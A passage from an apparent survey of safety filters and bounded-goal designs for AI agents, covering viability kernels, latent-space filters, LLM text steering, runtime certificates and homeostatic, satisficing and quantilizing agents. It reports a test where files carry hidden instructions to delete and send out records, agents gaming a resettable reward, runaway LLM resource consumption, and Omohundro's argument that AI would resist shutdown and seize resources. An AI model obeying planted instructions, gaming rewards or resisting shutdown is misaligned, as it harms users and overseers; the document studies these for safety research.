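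Solvers face difficulties beyond the number of variables. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) notes that existing solvers typically assume there is a formula for the best action and the worst disturbance. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) says that DeepReach needs a lot of data and struggles when a system has many variables combined with complex dynamics and constraints.

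### Checking a learned kernel

The simplest way to check a learned kernel is to compare it with one computed on a grid. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for the Dubins car, a standard model of a car that drives forwards and steers. The learned boundary closely followed the one from the grid. A competing method was about as accurate but took roughly 65 times as long to train. That method discounts the future, so its values shrink towards zero over long periods, and a small error in the network can then change a state's label from unsafe to safe. This comparison is possible only for small systems, because nobody has a grid solution for a system with, for example, 40 variables.

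Comparing volumes can be misleading, because a learned set that wrongly includes 5% of K and wrongly leaves out another 5% has the right volume. Lee and colleagues found that checks at the boundary revealed errors that volume-based measures could miss. These errors matter a great deal in a safety filter, which often has to act at the boundary.

Givens and colleagues offer a check that needs no reference solution. Suppose a network like theirs covers a length of time T and its residual is at most δ everywhere. Then treating every state with a learned value of δT or less as unsafe excludes all the truly unsafe ones. With δ = 0.05 and T = 1, the threshold rises from 0 to 0.05. But testing finitely many states gives only a probabilistic estimate of the largest residual, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic too.

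A designer can also repair a learned kernel. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) presents HJ-Patch, a method that starts from the almost-safe set a network has learned and updates only some of the states in each round, which saves work if most states are already correct. If the method converges, it produces the viability kernel of the starting set, as computed on the grid. It can therefore remove unsafe states from that set but can't add safe states that were missing from it. The proof assumes that the surroundings don't change and covers only the grid points, so the states between them still need a bound on the rounding error.

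## Applying the method to learned models and language-model agents

No known equations describe the behavior of a chatbot or of a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. To apply viability theory to such systems, a designer has to supply a state, a model of how the state changes, and a judge that identifies which states are failures. Usually the designer has to learn at least one of these from data, and an error in any of them can undermine the guarantee that the system stays within its limits.

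### A robot arm and a bag of Skittles

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learned all three from camera images. Their *latent safety filter* works inside a *world model*, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change it. The judge is a classifier that learns from images labelled as safe or failed. If its output ℓ(z) is negative for failures, the safety value of a latent state z is

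V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of the average V(next z)}.

V is negative wherever the world model predicts that failure is unavoidable. Another network learns to approximate V. When a proposed action would bring V down to a small threshold, the filter replaces it with the action predicted to be safest.

In the simplest test, a simulated car had to steer round an obstacle. Nakamura and colleagues computed the correct kernel on a grid and chose 250 states from which the car could avoid a collision. The learned safety controller avoided a collision from 240 of these states, and a version with access to the car's true position did so from 246. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

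In another simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It could touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against collisions would have been too strict. The comparison filter estimates the risk of failure and rejects actions when that risk is above a set level.

| Controller, 50 trials each | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
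|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, looser level | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, stricter level | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The last test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. A controller that had learned to lift the bag from the wrong end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model mispredicted how these bags would move. They acknowledge that the filter has no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the learned V can combine. The filter also needs retraining whenever the definition of failure changes. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses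 this with a filter that lets the user specify a failure at run time by supplying an image of it.

### Hazards missing from the state

A world model's latent state contains what helped the model make predictions, which may not include what matters for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) demonstrates this with a ball in a maze. A block in the maze appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. The experiment used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter using the world model's latent state refused the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116. A better classifier would hardly help, because the latent state contains almost no information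 about the block.

A designer can still limit how often such a filter fails by using *conformal calibration*. The designer computes the filter's danger score for hazards that were not used to train it, and sets the refusal threshold so that few of them score below it. Suppose there are 598 such hazards and the filter refuses every action that scores at least as high as the 11th lowest. A new hazard drawn in the same way then gets through with a probability of at most 11/599, or 1.8%, however poor the classifier is.

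A poor state makes the filter worse in other ways. Mootz and colleagues found this when they compared a filter based on the world model's latent state with one based on a separate network trained only to predict safety. They calibrated both filters to let through about 2% of hazards.

| Result | World model's latent state | Separate safety network |
|---|---|---|
| All hazards let through | 1.8% | 2.1% |
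| Hazards caused by the block let through | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached when filtering a planner | 39% | 72% |

The guarantee holds on average over all hazards, so a filter can meet it while missing many hazards of one kind. It also applies only to hazards like those in the calibration data, which came from random pushes. Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended it to the pushes a planner proposes. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes a related problem for software agents, where scores on recorded data and runs without the filter may not show how well the filter will work once blocking changes what an agent proposes next.

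### Steering text as it is written

Content filters for language models usually classify one output at a time. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes them as coarse approximations of safe sets, with no way to ensure that a conversation stays inside the set from one turn to the next.

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, tried to look ahead within a single response. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. The model's exact state includes stored results for every earlier token, so it grows with the text. Karnik and Bansal instead used the model's internal representation of the latest token as the state. The language model supplies the dynamics, and a classifier trained on tweets to detect offensive language scores the response.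 Another network predicts the worst score the rest of the response will reach. If that prediction is too low, the filter tries small random changes to the representation and keeps the one with the best predicted score.

The method was tested on prompts that had led five language models to write offensive text. Steering made between 54% and 85% of the responses inoffensive, depending on the model. For Llama2-7b, the monitor caught 98% of the responses that would have become offensive but also flagged 25% of the harmless ones. The steered responses were generally less closely related to the prompts than those from two competing methods.

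The same classifier defines failure, trains the predictor and scores the results. If it misses dangerous advice phrased politely, the filter will let the advice through and the test will count it as a success. The percentages therefore measure how well steering avoids outputs the classifier labels as failures, which may differ from how much harm it prevents. Karnik and Bansal call for judges that cover more kinds of harm.

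A safety margin can absorb some errors in the classifier that scores the text. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier barrier-function filters for language models keep a toxicity score below a threshold but let it come arbitrarily close. The paper's own filter keeps the score at least ε below the threshold. The paper treats the layers of the network as moments in time, so the state consists of the representations of all the tokens as they pass through the layers. The filter adjusts the first token to influence the last, which the classifier scores.

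The method needs a smooth classifier, so a designer may have to replace the intended one with an approximation. If the approximation's score stays at least ε below the threshold and the two scores never differ by more than η, the intended classifier's score stays at least ε − η below the threshold. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.04, a margin of 0.06 remains, but with η = 0.15 the guarantee is lost. Even when the guarantee holds, it does not protect against harmful text that both classifiers score low.

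Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a toy network with two tokens. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an earlier filter. The new filter's interventions were more than fifty times as strong as the earlier filter's, and 1.3% of its runs still violated the required margin of 0.1. The theorem rules out such violations for a filter that acts continuously, but the simulation ran in discrete steps. They make no claims about deployed language models.

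### Judging agents by what happens

When an agent's actions have measurable consequences, the judge can use the outcome instead of the text. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a filter called ReGuard in simulators that measured outcomes. In one, a shopping agent had to get a cart below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. If no five removals would bring the total below $50, the agent was bound to fail even before it reached checkout. The state was a language model's encoding of the page's text, and the judge was the budget minus the cart's total. ReGuard succeeded from 7 of 8 starting carts, while the small model it was built from succeeded from 5. GPT-4o also succeeded from 7, without special training.

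In a driving simulator, ReGuard received a written description of the car's surroundings and had to steer between obstacles. It failed in 18.8% of runs, compared with 13.2% for a filter with access to the true positions and 59% to 77% for general-purpose language models from 2024 and 2025 prompted to do the same job. ReGuard's judge was accurate because the simulator measured distances exactly, but its predictions of failure were poor, and it flagged only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail.

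Pandya and colleagues also tested a guardrail that stopped whenever it detected danger. It had the fewest failures, but only because stopping ended the simulation, while a real car would still be moving. ReGuard instead jointly learns when to intervene and what to do next, so it can act while recovery is still possible. It needs a simulator that reliably measures harm, and many of the tasks people give to agents don't have one.

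### A guarantee from logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) defines the state by a few yes-or-no facts that engineers choose, such as whether the agent is in a protected folder, whether it can write files and whether it has confirmation for a change. It uses no learned states or learned judges. Failure means that an irreversible harmful action has occurred. The action HALT, which hands control to a human, is always available.

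The model comes from logs of what happened after each action. Suppose an action has k possible outcomes and the estimate uses n logged examples, a number fixed in advance. With confidence 1 − δ, the true probabilities for all R pairs of state and action lie within a distance

β = √((2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ))

of the observed frequencies, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. With k = 2, R = 100, δ = 5% and n = 4,000, β is about 0.064. An outcome that never appeared in those 4,000 examples could therefore still have a probability of about 3.2%. The method assumes the worst probabilities within this distance, and the worst controller that obeys the filter, and calculates the risk of harm over a fixed number of steps. It then forbids actions until that risk is within a set budget.

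Baheri and Wei tested the filter on simulated file-system tasks, using logs from 4,000 runs by an agent that never did harm. A comparison filter that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities certified a risk of zero, yet an adversarial controller caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter allowed for every possible outcome of actions missing from the logs, so it blocked the harmful actions. They then ran seven controllers, six of them based on small language models, for 150 episodes each. In 39 of each controller's episodes, a file contained hidden instructions to delete records and send them out. Without the filter, 0% to 84.7% of each controller's episodes were unsafe, but none of the 1,050 episodes with the filter were. One language model also completed its task more often with the filter, in 38.7% of episodes instead of 3.3%, because blocking a premature action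 led it to get the confirmation it had skipped.

The guarantee covers any controller that obeys the filter, including one that changes its proposals after a refusal, so it avoids the problem that Ray describes. But it assumes that the chosen facts, together with the action, capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. If the rest of the history can shift the outcome probabilities by up to η, the bound on the risk rises by up to Tη/2 over T steps. With T = 10 and η = 0.01, this is 5 percentage points, the entire risk budget in the file-system test. Baheri and Wei offer a statistical test for whether outcomes depend on the rest of the history, which detected a problem when they removed the fact about confirmation. As they point out, passing the test doesn't prove that a set of facts is adequate.

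### The Agent Viability Framework

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, April 2026) takes the viability kernel, the exit time and the regulation map directly from Aubin. Its Agent Viability Framework describes an agent by statistics about its recent behaviour. The constraint set limits how far the agent's transactions and tool calls have drifted from a reference pattern, how unequally the system treats different groups of people, and how unstable it has become. The regulation map lets the governing software keep its current restrictions, tighten them or stop the agent.

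Marín and Chaudhary prove that the viability kernel under this map is not empty. This holds by construction because stopping is always allowed, so it doesn't show whether the agent can do any work within its limits. Baheri and Wei's method likewise always has a solution, a filter that permits only HALT, which they call safe and useless. The result also depends on stopping being harmless, which it isn't for an agent driving a car towards an obstacle. The stronger claim, that the agent can stay within its limits without being stopped, requires tightening to outpace the drift in its behaviour. Marín and Chaudhary present this as a hypothesis and leave experiments to later work.

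Marín and Chaudhary estimate the exit time from a single index, a weighted average of the distances to the three limits, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The software fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index and extends it to zero. If the index is 0.4 and falls by 0.01 per action, the estimate is 40 actions. But the index can stay positive after the agent breaks a limit. If the agent has broken the limit on drift and the distances are −0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the index is still 0.32. The framework also checks each limit separately, which reduces this problem. Marín and Chaudhary call the estimate conservative because, apart from errors in fitting the line, it is an upper bound on the time left. But an upper bound is unsafe as a warning, since the agent may break a limit sooner.

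The estimate also only extrapolates the agent's present course, so it doesn't show whether the agent is still in the viability kernel. Finding that out requires a model of how tighter restrictions would change the agent's behaviour, which a fitted line doesn't provide.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a much more ambitious use of the same ingredients. A guaranteed safe AI system would come with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a *world model*, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The world model describes how the system and its surroundings may behave, and the specification states a property the system must have, such as never leaving K. The verifier establishes that the system has this property according to the world model. The model can omit details, but it should cover every future effect relevant to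 the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible outcomes.

Baheri and Wei's filter is close to a small example of a system with a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model is the set of probabilities compatible with the logs, the specification is an upper limit on the risk of irreversible harm, and the verifier is the worst-case calculation. The filter works because engineers can list what a file command might do, but nobody has a comparable list of an essay's possible effects on its readers.

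A proof about a world model holds in the world only to the extent that the model is accurate. The maze example shows that a model can be good enough for planning and still omit a hazard. Supporters can reply that a world model may include its own uncertainty and that writing down the assumptions lets other people test them, both of which are real advantages over a filter with no stated assumptions. But the verifier must forbid more actions when the model allows for more possibilities, and the proof still doesn't cover outcomes that nobody thought to include. Specifications raise a similar difficulty. Software can check whether an agent has deleted a file, but checking "do no harm" requires a judge, which may be as limited as a classifier of offensive tweets.

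Progress towards the general version depends on learned world models that can be formally verified. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents these as a vision for the next generation of agents. It cites early results in which researchers could measure how far a learned model's simplified states departed from the original system. This measurement could give a verifier the margin it needs, if it also holds in situations the training data didn't cover.

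## Training agents with homeostatic or satisficing goals

A safety filter keeps an agent within limits whatever its goal. A designer can also build the limits into the goal. For agents that learn from experience, the best-known way to do this is *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, which the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed to explain how animals learn to look after their bodies.

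In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin derived the reward from the animal's needs, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, explain. Each need has a set point. The *drive*, d, measures how far the needs are from their set points, for example as a straight-line distance. The reward for each step is the fall in drive:

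rₜ = dₜ − dₜ₊₁.

Food therefore rewards a hungry animal and punishes an overfed one.

Over the first t steps, the rewards add up to (d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ), which equals d₀ − dₜ because the intermediate drives cancel. Since a drive is never negative, the total can't exceed d₀. An animal that makes itself hungry in order to enjoy eating gains nothing, because the rise in drive subtracts as much reward as the later fall adds.

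This plain total takes no account of how long the animal suffers. A drive that goes from 4 to 2 to 0 earns 4 in total, and so does one that stays at 4 for a step before falling to 0. Reinforcement learners usually discount the future, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ below 1. If the drive stays bounded, the total over an endless future is then

d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …).

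With γ = 0.9, the first course yields a discounted reward of 3.8 and the second 3.6. Maximising discounted reward is the same as minimising the discounted sum of future drives, and the total reward still can't exceed d₀.

An agent with this reward learns to act before a need arises. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a bell rang before each spell of cold, and the simulated animal learned to start shivering when the bell rang. The agent may also accept a larger deviation now to have smaller ones later, as the body does when it runs a fever to fight an infection.

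An agent rewarded for staying close to a set temperature is still a maximiser. A temperature 0.1 °C from the set point always scores better than one 0.2 °C away, so no range of temperatures counts as equally good. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) treat both homeostasis and satisficing as optimisation problems in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. They used optimisation to train an agent to play the video game Pong and reach whichever score they specified within a range, instead of the highest score.

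### The case for homeostatic goals

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that homeostatic goals would make AI systems safer. An agent that maximises an unbounded quantity can always gain by increasing it further. If each goal instead has a level that counts as enough, the agent can gain only by correcting its current deviations from those levels, which lowers the stakes of each decision.

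Pihlakas also expects homeostatic agents to balance their needs. An agent rewarded for the sum of its food and water can keep increasing its reward by collecting only whichever is easier to get. If the agent is instead penalized for the squared deviation of each need from its set point, it gains most by working on the need that is furthest off. For example, if one need is 6 units from its set point and another is 2 units away, moving the first one unit closer cuts the penalty by 11, while moving the second one unit closer cuts it by 3.

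An agent whose needs are all met can stop acting, and Pihlakas argues that it then has no strong reason to prevent people from giving it new targets. Safety measures also need a level that counts as enough, because an agent with an unlimited duty to be certain it has done no harm could spend all its resources on checking. Whether a bounded goal also removes the incentive to gather resources is a separate question.

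The argument applies only to the variables included in the drive. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated two agents, only one of which could reach food. That agent could eat the food or pass it to its partner. When its drive depended only on its own energy, it rarely shared, even if it could observe that its partner was starving. It learned to share when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own.

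### Tests on small worlds and language models

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) turned the argument into a set of benchmarks. Joel Pyykkö co-authored their first versions. An agent moves around a grid of 25 squares that contains food and, in some tests, water, coins or predators. In the homeostatic tests, it loses points whenever its food or water level is below a lower threshold or above an upper one.

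Pihlakas trained three standard learning algorithms, each with three network designs, for about a million steps per trial. Each combination had 100 trials, followed by test episodes of 400 steps. The language model GPT-4o-mini had one trial per benchmark, with one practice episode and one test episode. These are the average scores when the layout changed between episodes:

| Benchmark | Random actions | Trained agents | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
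|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, no upper limit | 0.85 | 0.50 to 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food within a band | −90.75 | −92.35 to −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and water within bands | −181.76 | −184.61 to −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The handwritten rules show that an agent can stay within the bands. The best learners and GPT-4o-mini did almost perfectly when more food was always better, so finding food was not the obstacle either. With a fixed layout, the best trained agent improved to −72.91 on the single band, still far below the handwritten rules. Averages can also hide rare failures. In some cases, Pihlakas saw agents do well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%.

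In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the navigation grid and tested language models. At each step, a model read the current levels and its latest rewards as text, then replied with how much of each resource to consume. The levels also rose or fell at random. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each had 10 trials of 100 steps on each benchmark.

GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku both largely succeeded at managing one need. With two independent needs, both often started well and then consumed far too much of one resource. In one run, GPT-4o mini began increasing its consumption at step 31, adding 5 units each step. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units in a single step, and the level was almost 11,000 above its target. In another run, it kept both needs near their targets for about 40 steps, then let one climb to 227 above its target. In a test where more of either resource was better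 but balance mattered, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the same resource from step 11 onwards and ended with 1,076 of one and 154 of the other. A hint about balance helped, but some runs still failed.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't give an overall failure rate. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that some runs succeeded to the end. They prefer to examine runs individually because failures start at different steps and affect different needs, and averages hide these differences. This is reasonable for describing the failures, but it doesn't show how common they are.

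One proposed explanation is that language models are biased towards maximising a single quantity, and another is that a model increasingly copies its own recent actions. The second fits the examples at least as well, because a model can continue the series 15, 20, 25 without any bias towards maximising the resource. Forgotten instructions are a less likely cause, because the failures came well before the models ran out of space for the conversation.

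Both models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer ones in a simulated stock market and instructed them to maximise profit. Most kept to that goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they received the history of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often drifted too. This supports the idea that models copy the behaviour in their history. The study doesn't show whether newer models can keep two needs within bands, because their goal was to maximise profit.

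### An action that resets the needs

Bounding the total reward seems to protect against *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing its task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent earned at most 1 point for reaching the goal, and less the later it arrived.

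The agent also had three needs, which it relieved by seeing new views, picking things up and opening or closing doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew by a fixed amount per step. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, initially 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the agent received the decrease in drive as an extra reward. In half of the runs, one otherwise useless action reset all three needs to zero.

Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, for two million steps per run. With the reset action, 2 of 80 runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, which ended with picking up a ball, none of the 20 runs with the reset action succeeded, while all 20 without it did.

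These agents did not maximise their reward. Because the sum telescopes, relief can add at most 0.75 to an episode's reward, however often the agent presses the reset, so an episode that doesn't solve the task earns at most 0.75. Metoyer computed shortest solutions for 200 layouts of the first task and found that pressing the reset once or twice on the way to the goal earned at least 1.46 on every layout, with discounting. The trained agents earned about 0.7. An agent that maximised this reward would press the reset a little and then solve the task, so the failure lies in the learning. However, Metoyer did this check after the experiments and assumed that the agent could see the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only a small area around them.

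The agents had not become skilled at pressing the reset either, and their choices remained close to random. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. Metoyer suggests that random behaviour already collects nearly all the relief. With seven actions, a random agent presses the reset about once every seven steps. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, the drive after seven steps is only about 0.006. The agent has little left to gain except the rare reward for reaching the goal, and the frequent small rewards for pressing may make that reward hard to learn from. Metoyer hasn't tested this explanation, but it fits the logs. The agent reached the goal at least once in all but one of the 80 runs, but learned to do so reliably in only a few.

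In one comparison, a reward that the agent could reset was worse than no extra reward at all. Agents trained on the task reward alone solved 11 of 20 runs. Adding relief raised this to 20, but adding both relief and the reset action lowered it to 1. Charging the agent for each press restored the task:

| Price per press | Runs solved | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
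| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

On a simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty for pressing exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer had expected the agents to keep pressing at penalties well above that, and predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would solve the task at a penalty of 0.1, but all 20 solved it.

This was one of the 9 hypotheses, out of 23, that failed. Several others concerned *farming*, in which an agent without the reset repeatedly picked up and dropped the key for relief. Farming became common in the first task when needs grew quickly, even though it earned far less than solving the task. At a growth of 1/30 per step, agents farmed in 18 of 20 runs. Metoyer predicted that farming would spread to the second task, but no run there was still farming at the end of training. A formula for how tempting farming would be also failed.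 So did the idea that agents fall into farming before they discover the goal, since starting them in the goal's room early in training made no difference. Metoyer had also expected needs that refill to speed up learning, but they didn't.

The results come from two small tasks and one learning algorithm, with almost the same settings throughout. Settings that encourage less random behaviour might change the outcome. Still, the bound removed the incentive to abandon the task but did not stop agents from abandoning it. The agents succeeded in regulating their needs, keeping the average drive to at most about 0.04. But the needs were a proxy for progress on the task, and the reset meant that low needs no longer indicated progress.

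### Accepting what is good enough

Satisficing agents follow Simon's idea of a threshold. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) study a rule for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. Each option has the value ρ(r − S), where ρ is its share of past trials, r is its average reward and S is the threshold. The agent picks the option with the highest value.

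Suppose option A has had 80% of the trials and an average reward of 0.6, while B has had 20% and an average reward of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, their values are 0.08 and 0.04, so the agent stays with A, which is good enough. With a threshold of 0.9, the values are −0.24 and −0.04, so it tries B. But each extra trial of B lowers B's value. If the average rewards stay the same, the agent ends up giving 40% of its trials to A and 60% to B, and never settles on either.

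In simulations, lowering an unattainable threshold in response to evidence reduced the losses. A threshold between the best and second-best options leaves only one acceptable choice, so satisficing becomes optimising. The number of acceptable choices therefore depends on the available options as well as the threshold.

"At least S" also permits an agent to maximise. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise, avoids this by aiming for an exact average, called the *aspiration*. Its agents plan with a model of the world, using a fixed algorithm instead of a learned one:

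1. For every state and action, compute the lowest and highest average total the agent could achieve from there.
2. Give each action the achievable value closest to the current aspiration.
3. Pick one action whose value is at or below the aspiration and one whose value is at or above it. Choose between them at random, with odds that make the average equal the aspiration.
4. After acting, set the new aspiration at the same relative position in the new state's range as the action's value had in the action's range.

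SatisfIA's example is a trip to buy apples. Walking always gets the agent to the market, and public transport gets it there in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Suppose the aspiration is 2.5 apples.

| Action | Achievable average | Value closest to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Take public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |

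The agent could walk with probability 5/6 and otherwise stay at home. If it walks, its new aspiration is 3, so it buys one pack, and the average is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. Or it could take public transport. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, its aspiration on reaching the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It then buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4. The average is 2/3 × 3.75, which is also 2.5.

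If the model is correct and the starting aspiration is achievable, the average always equals the aspiration. Step 3 ensures this for each choice. Step 4 preserves it because the ends of an action's range are averages of the ends of the ranges that may follow. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once, approximating the set of achievable averages with simple shapes such as triangles.

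The guarantee does little to constrain any single outcome. The agent always gets 0, 3 or 6 apples, never 2.5. SatisfIA warns that an agent told to restore the average global temperature could meet its aspiration by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. However, the two actions in step 3 don't have to be extreme. Many policies meet the same aspiration, and the project wants to pick ones with low variability or little impact on the world. Most of the safety therefore has to come from those extra criteria.

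### Sampling from trusted behaviour

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilizers* in 2016 as another way to limit optimisation. The designer supplies a reasonably safe distribution of actions, such as what people would do in the same situation. A quantilizer ranks these actions by how well they serve the goal and picks one at random from the best fraction q, weighting each by its probability in the original distribution.

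With q = 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected value of any non-negative harm rises at most tenfold. If people would cause a disaster in 1 case in 100,000, the quantilizer would cause one in at most 1 in 10,000. This limit applies even to harms that nobody has thought of. An aspiration doesn't provide such a limit, but it guarantees an average result and needs no trusted distribution.

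The guarantee weakens over a sequence of choices. Quantilizing three successive actions separately can make a harmful sequence up to 1,000 times as likely. Quantilizing whole policies avoids this, but SatisfIA points out that the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so a simple version soon becomes impractical. SatisfIA's own algorithm works one step at a time and keeps its guarantee.

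### Which designs keep limits

Penalising distance from a set point doesn't ensure that an agent stays within limits, as viability theory requires, because a large deviation in one variable can add less to the total penalty than moderate deviations in two. The same can happen over time. Suppose the limit is 3 units from the set point and the penalty is the squared distance. Staying at 2.9 for four steps gives a total penalty of 33.64, while spending one step at 4 and three at 0 gives 16. Without heavy discounting, an agent choosing between these to minimise the penalty will break the limit.

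Some designs, such as Yoshida and Man's later environments, end an episode if the agent's energy falls too low. An agent rewarded only for reducing its drive gets no reward after the episode ends, but it would also get none if it lived on with its drive unchanged. Dying at the limit therefore gives it the same total reward as staying at the limit forever. Unless the designer adds a separate penalty for dying, an agent that expects to spend the rest of its life close to starvation loses almost no reward by dying.

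A penalty that is zero throughout a band comes closer to a goal of staying within limits, since a perfect optimiser of this penalty alone would stay within them when starting from any state in the viability kernel. Pihlakas's benchmarks use such bands but also give points for food, which brings back trade-offs. The trained agents did not stay within the bands.

An aspiration acts as a limit in one special case, when an episode scores 1 if the system never leaves K and 0 otherwise, and the aspiration is an average score of 1. The agent can achieve this only if some policy is certain to keep the system in K until the episode ends. With an aspiration of 0.95, the agent would deliberately aim for a 5% chance of leaving K, even if it could avoid leaving. A range from 0.95 to 1 would allow a lower chance without requiring it.

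Quantilizers stay within limits only if the actions drawn from their trusted distribution do. All of these agents would stay within limits if they could choose only actions allowed by the regulation map of the viability kernel. They would then use their drive, aspiration or ranking only to choose among those actions.

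## Checking whether keeping limits rewards gaining power

An agent that has to make 100 paperclips by Friday can finish its task, but one that has to keep a room between 18 and 22 °C forever never finishes. The second agent has a reason to keep running, because the room may leave that range if someone switches it off. It also has a reason to gather resources, because a second heater or a larger fuel tank would help it through a colder night. *Instrumental pressure* is this incentive to gain resources, options or continued operation because they help with some other goal. The strongest form of the worry is that limits create more of this pressure than tasks do, because limits never stop applying and more distance from the edge always makes a breach less likely.

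Shutting down an agent breaks the limits only if the system would leave K without control. On a calm day, a cart at rest between its walls stays there with the controller off. A moving cart would hit a wall, but the controller can stop it first and then switch off safely. In a gusty wind, an uncontrolled cart may drift into a wall from anywhere on the track, so someone has to lock its wheels before switching the controller off. A designer can often provide a resting state in which the system stays in K without control, but a human body has no such state.

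### A chess robot that won't be unplugged

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro assumes that an intelligent system takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. The robot would therefore resist being turned off, because it could then play no more chess. It would also try to take more energy and matter to help it play, and nothing in its goal would give it a reason to care who gets hurt.

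The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such means *convergent* because they would help with a wide range of final goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes his observation that even agents that don't value their own survival for its own sake would, in many conditions, value it as a means.

Omohundro's argument applies directly to an agent that maximises its chance of staying within limits, but it doesn't apply to one that accepts any plan with a good enough chance, because that agent isn't looking for the action most likely to succeed. Omohundro also argues that inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, would travel in circles. To prevent such losses, a self-improving agent would turn itself into a maximiser of expected utility, and the first argument would then apply to it too.

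An agent with a fixed ceiling on risk does not maximise expected utility, because its preferences break the independence axiom. But its preferences aren't circular, and it can follow its original plan to the end if it carries its remaining risk allowance from step to step. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is also sceptical that every highly optimised agent must maximise expected utility, although Tarsney's theorems assume that agents do.

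### Counting the goals that favour survival

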